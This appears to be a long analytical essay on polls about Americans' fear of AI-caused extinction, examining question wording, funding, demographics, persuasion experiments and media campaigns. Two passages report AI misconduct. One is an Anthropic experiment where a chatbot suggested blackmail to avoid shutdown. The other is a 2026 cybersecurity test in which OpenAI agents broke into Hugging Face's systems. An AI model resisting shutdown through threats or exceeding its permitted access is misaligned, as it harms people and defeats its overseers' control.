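YouGov's first poll drew complaints that it had steered people towards AI, so the company ran another a few days later with 1,000 adult citizens. As YouGov explains, the new poll began by asking whether humanity would end within the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, whatever the cause. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI. People could say that AI was incapable of ending the human race, and the 10% who did skipped the question about concern. YouGov moved the question about a pause to the end so that nobody would read about the leaders' fears before answering the others.

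After all these changes, 46% were still at least somewhat concerned. The earlier questions had apparently not created the concern.

In the second poll, AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid (37%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so for some people "somewhat concerned" may mean little more than being willing to take the question seriously.

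Some of the answers were also inconsistent. Only 43% were concerned about the end of humanity in general, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that something will. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to people finding a specific story more convincing than a general one, a tendency that also seems to have affected Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers.

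The same thing happened in early 2026, when YouGov replaced "AI" in its question with "a technology" and 41% were concerned. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so more people should have been concerned about "a technology" than about either one. Naming a familiar threat seems to make people more likely to say they are concerned.

Other changes in wording have much larger effects. In early 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank close to the effective altruism movement, put the share at 48%. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, and the two polls asked the question differently. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, and offered fewer possible answers.

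### From 4% to 73%

Published figures for how many Americans believe in or fear extinction by AI vary widely. Some of the most quoted come from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Politico poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). YouGov (2025) asked yet another question, about the most likely causes of extinction.

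| Pollster and date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
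| YouGov, April 2023 | Likelihood that AI will end the human race | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction by AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% included AI |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction by AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
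| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% chose AI |

The highest figure comes from the mildest wording. A person who thinks the danger is remote can still be concerned that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, but might hesitate to express concern about AI ending the human race. How the pollsters collected answers probably matters too. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, and only 2% gave no opinion, whereas 18% of respondents to YouGov's online survey said they were not sure.

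Quinnipiac's 73% may also partly reflect general unease about AI. In March, 80% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned about AI when the question named no danger. The September poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI, so that coverage may have added to the effect of the wording.

Politico's 63% includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a report on the poll by the Russian news agency Interfax, gives the full answers. Of the 2,064 adults, 17% were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate risk and 15% a very small one. Another 7% saw no risk and 15% did not answer. A headline writer could accurately report that 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, that 37% see at least a significant risk,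 or that 78% see some risk. The word "moderate" might also mean a 5% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another.

Fewer people say extinction is likely when a poll sets a deadline. YouGov did not set one in 2023, so someone who expected machines to replace people in a thousand years could answer "very likely". When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely was half of YouGov's 44%, and it was lower still for the next ten years.

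Questions that make people choose between threats give the lowest figures for AI. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Someone who put the risk from AI at 20% and the risk from nuclear war at 30% would have chosen nuclear war, but most of these polls would count that person as believing in the risk from AI. YouGov allowed three choices in 2025, and the share that included AI was four times as large. The 4% is therefore a poor measure of how many people take the danger seriously, although it does show how few considered AI the most likely cause.

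The figure was 53% in a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, about twice what The Argument found eight months later. Concern in YouGov's own series rose slightly between June 2025 and spring 2026, so opinion is unlikely to have halved, and the gap must come mostly from differences between the polls. One known difference is that The Argument surveyed registered voters, who are older and better educated than adults in general, but that alone could hardly explain 26 points.

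### What happens when people give a number?

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. Half of the public would give 15% or less, and the most common answer was about 1%. About 13% would say there was no chance.

The median of 15% is three times the 5% that AI researchers gave Grace that year, though her question was different. Possibly neither group means its number literally. Rethink Priorities warned that people who give a percentage do not necessarily understand how likely an event with that percentage is, and that answers could depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Answers did change a lot when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead.

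Percentages at least separate people who think extinction is barely possible from those who expect it. But a reporter who had only the average could write that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction, even though the most common view was that it would almost certainly not happen.

### Who paid for the polls?

A sceptic might suspect that the AI safety camp pays for alarming polls. Rethink Priorities funded its June 2023 poll itself and said the April results could inform "advocacy efforts" to reduce the risk. The Argument has taken money from Dustin Moskovitz and his foundation.

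But these two pollsters have the closest ties to the movement and reported some of the lowest figures. The highest came from Quinnipiac, a university with no evident stake in the argument. Rethink Priorities also criticised YouGov's question as ambiguous, saying that "concerned" could refer to how likely people thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

Rethink Priorities may have had practical reasons for caution, because campaigners who overestimate public support will plan badly. In June 2023 it asked a less demanding question, whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. People often agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't shown an opposing one, and this one said only that AI should be a priority alongside other dangers. Rethink Priorities cautioned that those who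 agreed might not support any particular policy.

### Few people make it a priority

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

Subtracting one from the other leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected it. This means about two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two did not think extinction was likely. They were presumably thinking of jobs, data centres or something else.

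The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and health care, counts as not caring. Even someone who sincerely expects extinction may think it is a long way off or that politicians can do nothing about it. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their own lives.

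Rethink Priorities found the same gap three years earlier by asking how much people worried about AI in their daily lives. In April 2023 an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. In June, just after newspapers around the world had reported the extinction statement, 68% still worried only a little or not at all. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry. Expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry, perhaps because people can more easily picture losing a job than the end of humanity.

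People worry more about other dangers from AI than about extinction. In spring 2026 YouGov also asked about 15 other harms. The share who were "very concerned" was 63% for misleading deepfakes, 57% for a decline in human oversight of decisions, 54% for the loss of privacy and 45% for the replacement of jobs. Social bias came last at 37%, still twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race. The AI ethics camp's subjects therefore worry far more people than extinction, the safety camp's best-known subject.

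No comparable poll shows whether AI climbed the list of priorities after Jacob Coxon's resignation that September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but people follow many stories that do not affect how they vote.

### Support for rules is wider than fear of extinction

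In spring 2026, 75% of American adults told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, and 45% were concerned that it could cause human extinction. At least 30% therefore wanted more regulation without being concerned about extinction. Sanders and other politicians who have that fear can win support for strict laws from people who do not share it, and polls on regulation are a poor measure of how many people do.

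YouGov tested how much the wording of a policy question affects the answers. In its first poll of April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development after reading about the open letter. In the second, each person was randomly given one of three versions of the question. Support was 57% with the plain question, 61% with the first poll's wording, and 60% with a version that added the critics' case against the letter. The critics' arguments had almost no effect, perhaps because few people had a reason to oppose a short pause.

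Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" technology leaders and also included an opposing view. It found 51% in support and 25% against. It also estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

By September 2026 pollsters were asking about a slowdown that company heads themselves had called for:

- 48% told Politico that development should pause to reduce the risks, and 31% that it should continue.
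- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad.
- 47% told Quinnipiac University that companies should slow down, and another 30% that they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

The fall from 57% or more in 2023 to 48% in Politico's poll does not show that support for a pause has weakened, because the polls asked different questions. In 2023 people could only support or oppose a six-month pause, whereas Politico offered continued development, with its benefits, as the alternative. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted AI companies to slow development but not stop it.

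Even more people agreed on rules for AI. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. The poll also suggests that people wanted protection from misuse more than from the danger Yudkowsky warns about, since 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

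More people want rules for AI than trust anyone to make those rules work. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 24% said they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Four months earlier, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that two-thirds did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use.

### AI itself has become less popular

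Americans became more negative about AI in general during 2025 and early 2026. In Quinnipiac polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports annual research with Bentley University, shows a similar change. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, though it had been 40% in 2023.

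Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has the longest series, and its timing is different. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and more than a third do, so someone who moved from mild to strong concern would not change the result.

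Concern about extinction peaked in 2023, fell, and then returned to about the same level, much as Gallup's figures did. It also rose with general pessimism in YouGov's own surveys. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%, and the share concerned about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. Many people may answer both questions according to how they feel about AI that month. If so, the rise since 2024 is weak evidence that more people have accepted the argument that AI could end humanity.

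The two can also change separately. Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life again in September 2026, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, and 53% expected more harm than good, slightly fewer than in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose only from 36% in August to 39%, though that was the highest since the question was first asked in March. The warnings do not seem to have changed many people's view of AI in their own lives.

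### Party, age and sex

In 2023 liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives that AI would end humanity, but by September 2026 they were 17 points more concerned. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll the gap between the parties was still small, with 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned. Independents were lowest, at 38%, partly because 22% were not sure.

According to Interfax, Politico's poll also found that 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, and notes that the pollsters assigned people to a party based on their 2024 vote.

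Democrats and Republicans disagree more about AI in general than about extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The smaller divide on extinction may help to explain how Sanders and Bannon could both campaign on it.

Republicans even look more worried about AI than Democrats when people have to choose between threats. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for AI. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023, when an estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI as the single most likely cause.

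Young and old people are now about equally likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. In spring 2026, the figures were 43% for the younger group and 44% for the older one. Each age group had at most a few hundred people, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce. Because concern fell among younger people and rose among older people, the national figure stayed about the same.

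However, Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, and Quinnipiac found that 81% of the youngest adults expected it to reduce job opportunities. Young adults seem to dislike AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

Men and women are about equally concerned about extinction, at 45% and 46% in spring 2026, although slightly more women were "very concerned". Women are more concerned about AI in general. In March, 44% of women and 32% of men told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. In 2023, women were also more likely than men to support a pause, even though they were less likely to think that AI would become more intelligent than people.

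People who are more familiar with AI seem to be more concerned that it could cause human extinction. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were probably younger, and younger people were more concerned at the time. But there was a similar pattern for knowledge in late 2024, when 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of everyone. People rated their own knowledge, so some may have known mainly that experts were worried.

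### Outside the United States

Most polling on extinction is American, and no other country seems to have a series as long as YouGov's. The best recent comparison between countries is Politico's September 2026 poll, which covered 12,407 people in six countries, according to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian news report. The figures were 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany.

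The report describes these figures as the share of people who see a danger in uncontrolled AI. But the American figure matches the 48% who wanted a pause, not the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, so the list probably compares support for a pause. If so, Americans are close to the British, Canadians and French. Spain appears to be the most relaxed of the six countries, with 39.8% in favour of continuing development.

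In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week of warnings, but it covers AI's effects in general. NatCen (2025), the research institute that runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with right-wing views were more favourable to a range of AI uses. In the United States, Republicans are likewise less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious.

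*What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion across countries by the think tank GovAI, describes mixed evidence on whether people feel more positive or negative about AI and how that is changing. It also reports a pattern similar to the American gap between belief and priority. People in many countries expect AI to increase unemployment, but most people in North America and Europe do not expect it to take their own job in the next few years.

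## What changed people's minds?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames American consumers' hostility to the technology on campaigners he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The campaigners would like to believe that their warnings work, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate the campaigners' influence.

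The timing of changes in opinion doesn't fit this theory well. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April, although Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the Center for AI Safety's statement had made headlines in between. Concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book that September. From June 2025 to the following spring, it rose by only two points, which could be chance.

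Worry about AI in daily life also barely rose between Rethink Priorities' polls in April and June 2023, before and just after the extinction statement. If you picked one person at random from each poll, there would be a 52% chance that the person from June worried more, where 50% would mean no difference.

Even if coverage and concern had risen together, the coverage might not have caused the concern. A powerful new AI model can frighten people and give reporters something to write about. Editors may run more stories about a danger because their readers already fear it. Worried people may also read more about AI, which could explain why those who say they know a lot about it are more concerned about extinction.

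Other things changed in the same years. Americans started using AI, feared for their jobs, and learned that companies wanted to build data centres near their homes. They heard the heads of AI companies warn about their own products and read about AI systems that misbehaved. YouGov measured opinion on extinction six times in three years, which is too few to separate overlapping causes.

### What happens when people read the argument?

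An experiment can test whether warnings change people's minds by choosing at random who reads them. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading five headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference among 718 people who read neutral articles. They also gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed, and the result on whether humans might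 lose control of AI was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues found very strong evidence that people's views on AI's effect on society had shifted. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found that the answers were about 147,000 times more probable if views had shifted than if they had not. This number measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, not the size of the shift.

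The result on safety testing is less certain. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and did not compare this group's change with anyone else's. The second set of questions may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of the reading.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* tested individual articles and videos on Americans and Dutch people in ten surveys of 50 participants each. It reports that between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the item, gave a higher probability of extinction afterwards. But the study counted any increase as a success and treated a decrease the same as no change. If 13 people in a survey had raised their estimates and 13 had lowered them by the same amount, it would still have reported that awareness rose in 26% of participants.

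Noah C. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, got a much less impressive result. It showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an AI-written summary. The average estimate of the risk rose by 1.3% when people saw only the arguments. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The size of the change also depended on whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons.

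Wilson and AI Impacts probably got such different results because they asked different questions. Wilson asked people how much their views had changed, just after they had read something meant to change those views. Many will have given the answer he seemed to want. People can also become more concerned about a danger without thinking it more likely.

A conventional news story about extinction quotes a sceptic. If the AI Impacts result is right, a balanced story like this may persuade fewer readers than an opinion piece such as Yudkowsky's in TIME, even if it makes more readers think about the subject.

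None of these researchers seems to have surveyed the same people again weeks later. Hou and colleagues measured opinions in a single session that took 38 minutes on average, and they say repeated exposure might work differently. Its effects could build up over months of news, or the effect of one article could disappear by the next morning.

### Why extinction is a hard message to sell

Persuading people that a danger exists does not necessarily make them act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, the campaigners who doubted that talk of extinction holds the public's attention, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential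 growth, and cannot connect extinction to their own lives.

Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and why. Its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed. The most common, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, 22% said it was not a threat yet, and 9% said that people would always control it.

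Most of these objections are about urgency rather than whether a machine could outwit people. Explaining how a superintelligence might escape would not answer someone who thinks climate change is more pressing. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems came first (43% compared with 28%). However, people do not always know why they hold an opinion, and the reasons they write down may be ones they thought of afterwards.

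### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement. Its poll did not test different messengers, so it cannot show whether people agreed because Hinton and the company heads had signed the statement or because it sounded reasonable.

Surveys about trust give some clues. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trusted on AI safety, the leading answers included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. People who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on the companies that make it. The institute campaigns on AI safety, and two of the trusted groups resemble its allies, so an independent poll would be more convincing.

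ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports that AI scientists ranked last for trust among the fields covered by a PNAS Nexus study, which surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. This is compatible with the finding that people trust professors more than companies on AI, since they can still trust climate scientists more than either. However, people who trust a group don't necessarily change their minds when one of its members speaks.

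In 2023, women were more likely than men to support a pause in AI development. Some people in the movement worry that too many of its messengers are men from the technology world, but this finding suggests that those messengers did not make women less receptive to the warning than men.

Researchers could easily test whether the source of a warning matters by showing everyone the same text and randomly attributing it to Hinton, Sam Altman, a journalist or nobody. Altman's version might be less persuasive because few people trust the heads of AI companies, or more persuasive because he would be admitting a danger in his own product.

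### Paid videos, podcasts and a documentary

Campaigners can also reach the public without newspapers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns about the danger of superintelligence, pays popular YouTube creators to cover it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the 2025 and 2026 videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total by April 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a science channel hosted by Hank Green, got 1.8 million.

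Green does not seem to have been persuaded himself. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants to show his audience a range of views. An advertisement can work even if its presenter has doubts, but the 1.8 million views don't show how many people were persuaded.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The newspaper gives no total audience for those projects and no price for ControlAI's deals, so their cost per viewer is unclear. At the institute's planned rate, ten million views a month would cost one cent each, and one million would cost ten cents each. The cost of changing one viewer's mind would be much higher, and calculating it would require an experiment.

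Some of this money comes with conditions that the Tarbell Center says it does not impose on reporters. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their content in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work meet this requirement, so the fellowship may not produce many about extinction. One fellow, the TikTok creator Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs.

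Creators learn quickly what draws an audience. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video drew few viewers until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it then reached 10 million views. Editors also have an incentive to choose alarming headlines.

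Podcasts give the argument much more time than news stories do. The episode of The Last Invention about AI "doomers" lasts 57 minutes and features Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company and advises ControlAI. Its advertisers were a news comparison service, a free speech organisation and a bedding company, so a programme can give the argument a sympathetic hearing without depending on the movement's donors. The makers call the programme a success but give no audience figure for the episode.

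The trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* features the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish and had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. The view count does not show how many people saw the film.

The polls show no sign that these videos changed many minds. A large effect should appear first among young Americans, who probably watch the most online video, but concern about extinction fell among adults under 30 between April 2023 and spring 2026. The videos might have prevented a larger fall, and many of their viewers live outside the United States.

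### Did the Hugging Face break-in change opinion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody died, but the thought experiment of an AI that escapes and attacks someone now had a real example.

Analysts at The Argument had expected an event like this to matter. In their poll from just before the summer, few voters made AI a priority. Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would change that and worried that the answer was "a crisis". Lakshya Jain compared such a crisis to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected the right to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning the ruling would be unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened.

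The polls do not show a jump of that kind after the break-in. In Quinnipiac University's polls, respondents were no more likely in September than in March to expect AI to do harm in daily life. Reuters/Ipsos recorded a small rise between August and September, but Anthropic's staff were also giving their warnings then.

These questions are about AI in general, so someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing either answer. YouGov's question about extinction would be a better test, but its latest national figure dates from the spring. By September, YouGov was reporting higher concern among liberals than in 2023, but the increase could have come at any time in those three years.

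Politico's September poll came too late to measure the effect of the break-in alone. It ran from the 13th to the 15th, when warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The 63% of respondents who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity may have been thinking of the break-in, the warnings, both or neither. Politico also has no matching figure from June for comparison.

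The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is better placed to measure the effect. It asked about 1,300 Americans a set of core questions about AI in February and March, and asked a similar number the same questions in June and July. A third round would show how opinion had moved since. The center should also ask whether people had heard of the break-in, because it could not have directly changed the minds of those who hadn't.

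Campaigners have already found a use for the Hugging Face break-in in their messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in late July and August, in which people turned a dial to show their reaction to messages as they heard them. The most effective story began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the break-in, and only then to a future catastrophe.

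The story worked with men and women, and with liberals and conservatives. Engagious was testing support for safety rules rather than belief that AI could cause extinction, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. But the order of the story addresses an objection that people gave Rethink Priorities, that AI was not a threat yet. The break-in may have mattered more as an example in an argument than as news.

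### Which explanation has the best evidence?

Fear for jobs is the best-supported reason for Americans' growing dislike of AI. Renbarger (2026), in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI*, reviewed 13 polls and found that job loss was the biggest fear "hands down". In late 2024, 72% of respondents to a YouGov poll were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to AI, according to MarketingProfs. In spring 2026, only 55% of employed people YouGov polled were unconcerned. The two groups may not be exactly comparable, but the difference is large. Concern about extinction rose over the same period.

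Job fears explain dislike of AI better than they explain fear of extinction. In June 2026, Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Yet this age group was less concerned about extinction in 2026 than in 2023.

Opposition to data centres comes second. Alberto, a newsletter writer, collected dozens of poll results in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*. Alberto reports that the share of Virginia voters comfortable with a data centre nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026. In Wisconsin, the share of Democrats who thought the costs of large data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 56% to 85% in four months, while the share of Republicans who thought so rose only from 53% to 55%.

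Concern about extinction has similarly risen among liberals but not among conservatives. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones, at least until late 2024, so news coverage does not easily explain the difference. Liberals may have turned against AI for other reasons and then become more willing to believe it could end humanity. Bernie Sanders may also have persuaded some of them, but no poll distinguishes between these two explanations.

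The extinction argument ranks third. It would rank first if the only question were what can change people's answers, because Hoes and Gilardi tested it in a randomized experiment. But the effects were small, nobody has shown that they last, and national concern did not rise after the best-known warnings.

Warnings from inside AI companies rank fourth. They came just before the striking polls of September 2026, when Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were all calling for slower development, but there are no earlier figures to compare those polls with. The Hugging Face break-in ranks fifth because answers to the general questions pollsters asked both before and after it barely changed.

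Personal use of AI is a weak explanation for the change in opinion. In April 2026, 51% of people aged 14 to 29 used generative AI at least once a week, almost the same as a year earlier, even though young adults had become more worried about it. This suggests that the industry should not count on people worrying less once they have tried its products.

Older films about hostile machines did the least to change people's minds. Among people who rejected the extinction statement, only 3% told Rethink Priorities that the fear was science fiction. *The Terminator* may affect what people imagine when a pollster mentions AI, but it was as familiar in late 2024, when concern about extinction was lowest, as in 2026.
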